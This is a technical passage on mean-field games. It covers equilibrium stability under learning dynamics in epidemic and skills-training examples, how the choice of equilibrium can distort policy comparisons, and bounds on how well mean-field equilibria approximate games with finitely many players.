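where A is the advantage of contact over no contact and η is the speed of adjustment. If agents act at independent times, linearising both equations shows that the endemic equilibrium is stable for every η. Unless η is tiny, infection and contact spiral towards it, and the swings halve about every 117 periods.

When agents move simultaneously, this rule becomes mirror descent with one population update per round, and it is stable only for η below about 0.16. Above that value, all agents react at once to the same infection figures and overshoot.

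Elokda and colleagues expect people to revise their policies no faster than their states change, whereas in two-timescale learning algorithms policies change faster than states. Such an algorithm may be a good way to compute an equilibrium, but its path does not predict how a society would reach it.

An equilibrium can also be stable under a fixed policy but unstable once agents respond. In the skills game from the section on ordered games, the middle equilibrium has a skilled share of 0.506, and agents there train with a probability strictly between 0 and 1. If they kept that probability fixed, any gap between the skilled share and 0.506 would halve each period. But a slightly higher share makes training more attractive, so more agents train and the share rises further. However slowly agents adjust, the skilled share moves away from 0.506 towards 0.2 or 0.8.

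Agents may also look ahead instead of reacting to current conditions. Neumann cites a 2013 proof by Gomes and colleagues that, under certain assumptions, populations of agents who correctly foresee the whole path converge to the stationary equilibrium, and she gives such results as one reason for studying stationary equilibria. The epidemic also has a path to equilibrium that agents correctly foresee, if they act at independent times. Starting from 1 per cent infected, everybody has full contact for about six periods, until the infected share reaches 0.106. Susceptible agents then reduce their contact to 0.224, which keeps the share at that level.

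Elokda and colleagues doubt that the long run is the right thing to study in epidemics. An epidemic can take very long to reach it, and if recovery brings immunity, the disease has usually disappeared by then. They find it more interesting to study how people react to current infection levels. Their objection is weaker for a disease without immunity, as in the example here, but the slow return to equilibrium is a reason to take it seriously.

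### Which equilibrium to compare

When a game has several equilibria, the method and the starting point together determine which one a researcher finds. In the game with two beach bars where people like company, Magnino and colleagues found that mirror descent and particle swarm search reached different equilibria. They therefore advise researchers always to show the equilibrium as well as its exploitability. Which equilibrium is found hardly affects average rewards in this game, because the two bars are mirror images, but it matters a great deal in the epidemic.

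Suppose a new treatment doubles the recovery rate from 0.1 to 0.2. In the disease-free equilibrium nothing changes, and the average agent's total is still 10. In the endemic equilibrium infection does less harm, so people take more risks. The contact probability rises from 0.224 to 0.474 and the infected share from 0.106 to 0.156. Being infected now lowers an agent's total by 14.3 instead of 21.1, but the infected share grows by the same factor as this loss shrinks, so the average total stays at −2.2. The treatment doesn't change average welfare in either equilibrium, but a researcher who used bisection for the old recovery rate and frozen-kernel iteration for the new one would report a rise from −2.2 to 10 and credit the treatment with eradicating the disease.

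To eradicate the infection, a treatment would have to change which equilibria are stable. At full contact, a small infection grows by a factor of 1.5 minus the recovery rate. Once the recovery rate reaches 0.5, the infection dies out whatever people do, and the endemic equilibrium no longer exists.

If several equilibria are stable, the one the population reaches depends on its history. In the skills game, a population that starts at a skilled share of 0.2 stays there under a permanent training subsidy of 2 per cent. A subsidy of 61 per cent makes training worthwhile even at a share of 0.2. If everybody then trains, the share rises to 0.5 after one period and 0.65 after two, which is above the threshold of 0.506. The government can then withdraw the subsidy, and the share will still rise to 0.8. This assumes that agents expect the current share to last. Comparing stationary equilibria with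 and without a permanent subsidy would miss this policy, because the rules of the game are the same before and after the temporary subsidy.

### How many agents are enough

Mean-field equilibria are useful for real games only if they are nearly equilibria with N players. Yardim and colleagues let N agents start in states drawn independently from μ\* and follow π\*. The reward and the kernel then depend on the actual shares of agents in each state, which fluctuate around μ\*. The error is the most one agent could gain by deviating from π\*.

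If the population update is non-expansive, they prove that the error is at most of order

(1−γ)⁻³/√N.

The proof tracks the random errors over time. Each period adds a sampling error of order 1/√N to the shares. A non-expansive update does not magnify earlier errors, so after t periods the actual shares are off by at most order t/√N. This changes the reward in period t by a similar amount, and the discounted sum of these changes is of order (1−γ)⁻²/√N. With kernel coupling, every earlier error has also changed the deviating agent's own probability of being in each state. The errors of the first t periods add up to order t²/√N, and their discounted sum gives the third factor of 1/(1−γ).

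The bound therefore grows quickly with the effective horizon. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by 1,000, and offsetting that increase takes a million times as many agents.

The endemic policy in the epidemic narrowly fails the condition because its update magnifies differences by up to 1.2 per cent per period when the infected share is below about 0.053. Above that share, the update shrinks them.

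### A game that magnifies chance

Without non-expansion, the error can fall much more slowly. For every γ above 1/√2 (about 0.71) and every N, Yardim and colleagues construct a game with six states and two actions whose only mean-field equilibrium has an error of at least order

N^(−log₂(1/γ)).

Two of the states are Left and Right. An agent in either one chooses action A or B and moves to one of four memory states, which record its side and its choice. One period later it returns to Left or Right. At any time about half the agents are choosing and the other half are in memory states, and the two groups swap places each period.

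The kernel tends to move agents away from the more crowded side. If a fraction q of a group was on the left, each member goes right in the next round with probability ½ + 3(q − ½), cut off at 0 and 1. With 51 per cent on the left, each member goes right with probability 53 per cent, so the majority changes sides and its lead triples.

Action A is a bet that the agent's own side is larger, and action B is a bet that the other side is. Apart from small adjustments, a correct bet earns a reward of 1, and a wrong bet earns the size of the smaller side divided by the size of the larger. A continuum of agents that starts evenly split stays evenly split, so both bets give the same reward. A small extra reward for the less popular action is meant to make an even mixture of A and B the only equilibrium.

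A finite group splits exactly evenly only by luck. With a million agents, each group has about 500,000 members, and the share on one side typically differs from one half by 0.07 percentage points. This gap triples every round, so after about six rounds, or twelve periods, the whole group is on one side. From then on, its members move from side to side together. With 100 agents, the group reaches this point in about four periods.

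An agent who always plays A can exploit this without knowing which side is larger, because most agents are on the larger side. If the larger side has a share q, always playing A earns 2(q − ½)²/q more per round than mixing evenly. The gain is 0.0004 when q is 0.51 and 0.5 when the group is unanimous (q = 1).

The rate is slow because of the delay before this gain appears. The proof relies only on the lead doubling each round, which leaves room for new sampling errors. A round lasts two periods, so the lead grows by a factor of √2 per period. Doubling the number of agents shrinks the initial lead by the same factor, so the breakdown comes only one period later and the discounted gain is multiplied by γ. At γ = 0.9, halving the error takes 6.6 doublings, or about 96 times as many agents.

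| Discount factor γ | Effective horizon | Increase in N that halves the error, 1/√N rate | Increase in N that halves the error, slow rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 | 4 times | 9 times |
| 0.9 | 10 | 4 times | 96 times |
| 0.95 | 20 | 4 times | 11,700 times |
| 0.99 | 100 | 4 times | 6 × 10²⁰ times |

The construction chooses the extra reward for the less popular action after N is known, and makes it exponentially small in N. So the theorem shows only that there is a bad game for each population size, not that a single game's error falls this slowly as N grows. Any game with this kernel would still magnify chance differences, because the magnification does not depend on that reward.

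For games with a fixed number of periods H, a similar construction gives an error proportional to H unless N is at least of order 2ᴴ. With 50 periods, that is about 10¹⁵ agents. Yardim and colleagues point out that over a long horizon, this N-player game has a simple approximate equilibrium in which agents follow one policy that does not change with time. The N-player game is therefore not especially hard here, but the mean-field equilibrium is a poor approximate solution to it.

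### A finite epidemic

The six-state equilibrium fails because sampling alone disturbs it. The disease-free equilibrium is also unstable, but sampling doesn't disturb it. If nobody is infected in μ\*, nobody is infected in a sample from it, so full contact is an exact equilibrium for any number of players. A small approximation error therefore doesn't guarantee robustness to disturbances from outside the model. In a large population with full contact, a single imported case has only about a 16 per cent chance of dying out, and otherwise it starts a lasting outbreak.

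The endemic equilibrium has the opposite weakness, because with finitely many agents the infection eventually disappears by chance and nothing in the model brings it back. The only stationary state is then the healthy one. Under the endemic equilibrium's policy, the number of infected people fluctuates with a standard deviation of roughly 0.9√N. With 10,000 agents that is about 92 people around an average of 1,056, which hardly matters. With 100 agents it is about 9 around an average of 11, so the infection can easily disappear. With 1,000 agents the infection lasts for tens of thousands of periods on average. The endemic equilibrium describes the population before extinction, and the time to extinction grows exponentially with N.

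Finite games can also have equilibria with no mean-field counterpart. Neumann reports a result by Doncel and colleagues (2016) that some sequence of N-player equilibria converges to a mean-field equilibrium as N grows if strategies depend only on an agent's own state and on time. Convergence can fail if strategies may also depend on the current population distribution. With finitely many players, one agent's deviation changes the distribution slightly, so the others can detect it and retaliate. The threat of retaliation can sustain behaviour that would otherwise not be optimal. In a continuum, the threat disappears because a single agent's deviation does not change the distribution.
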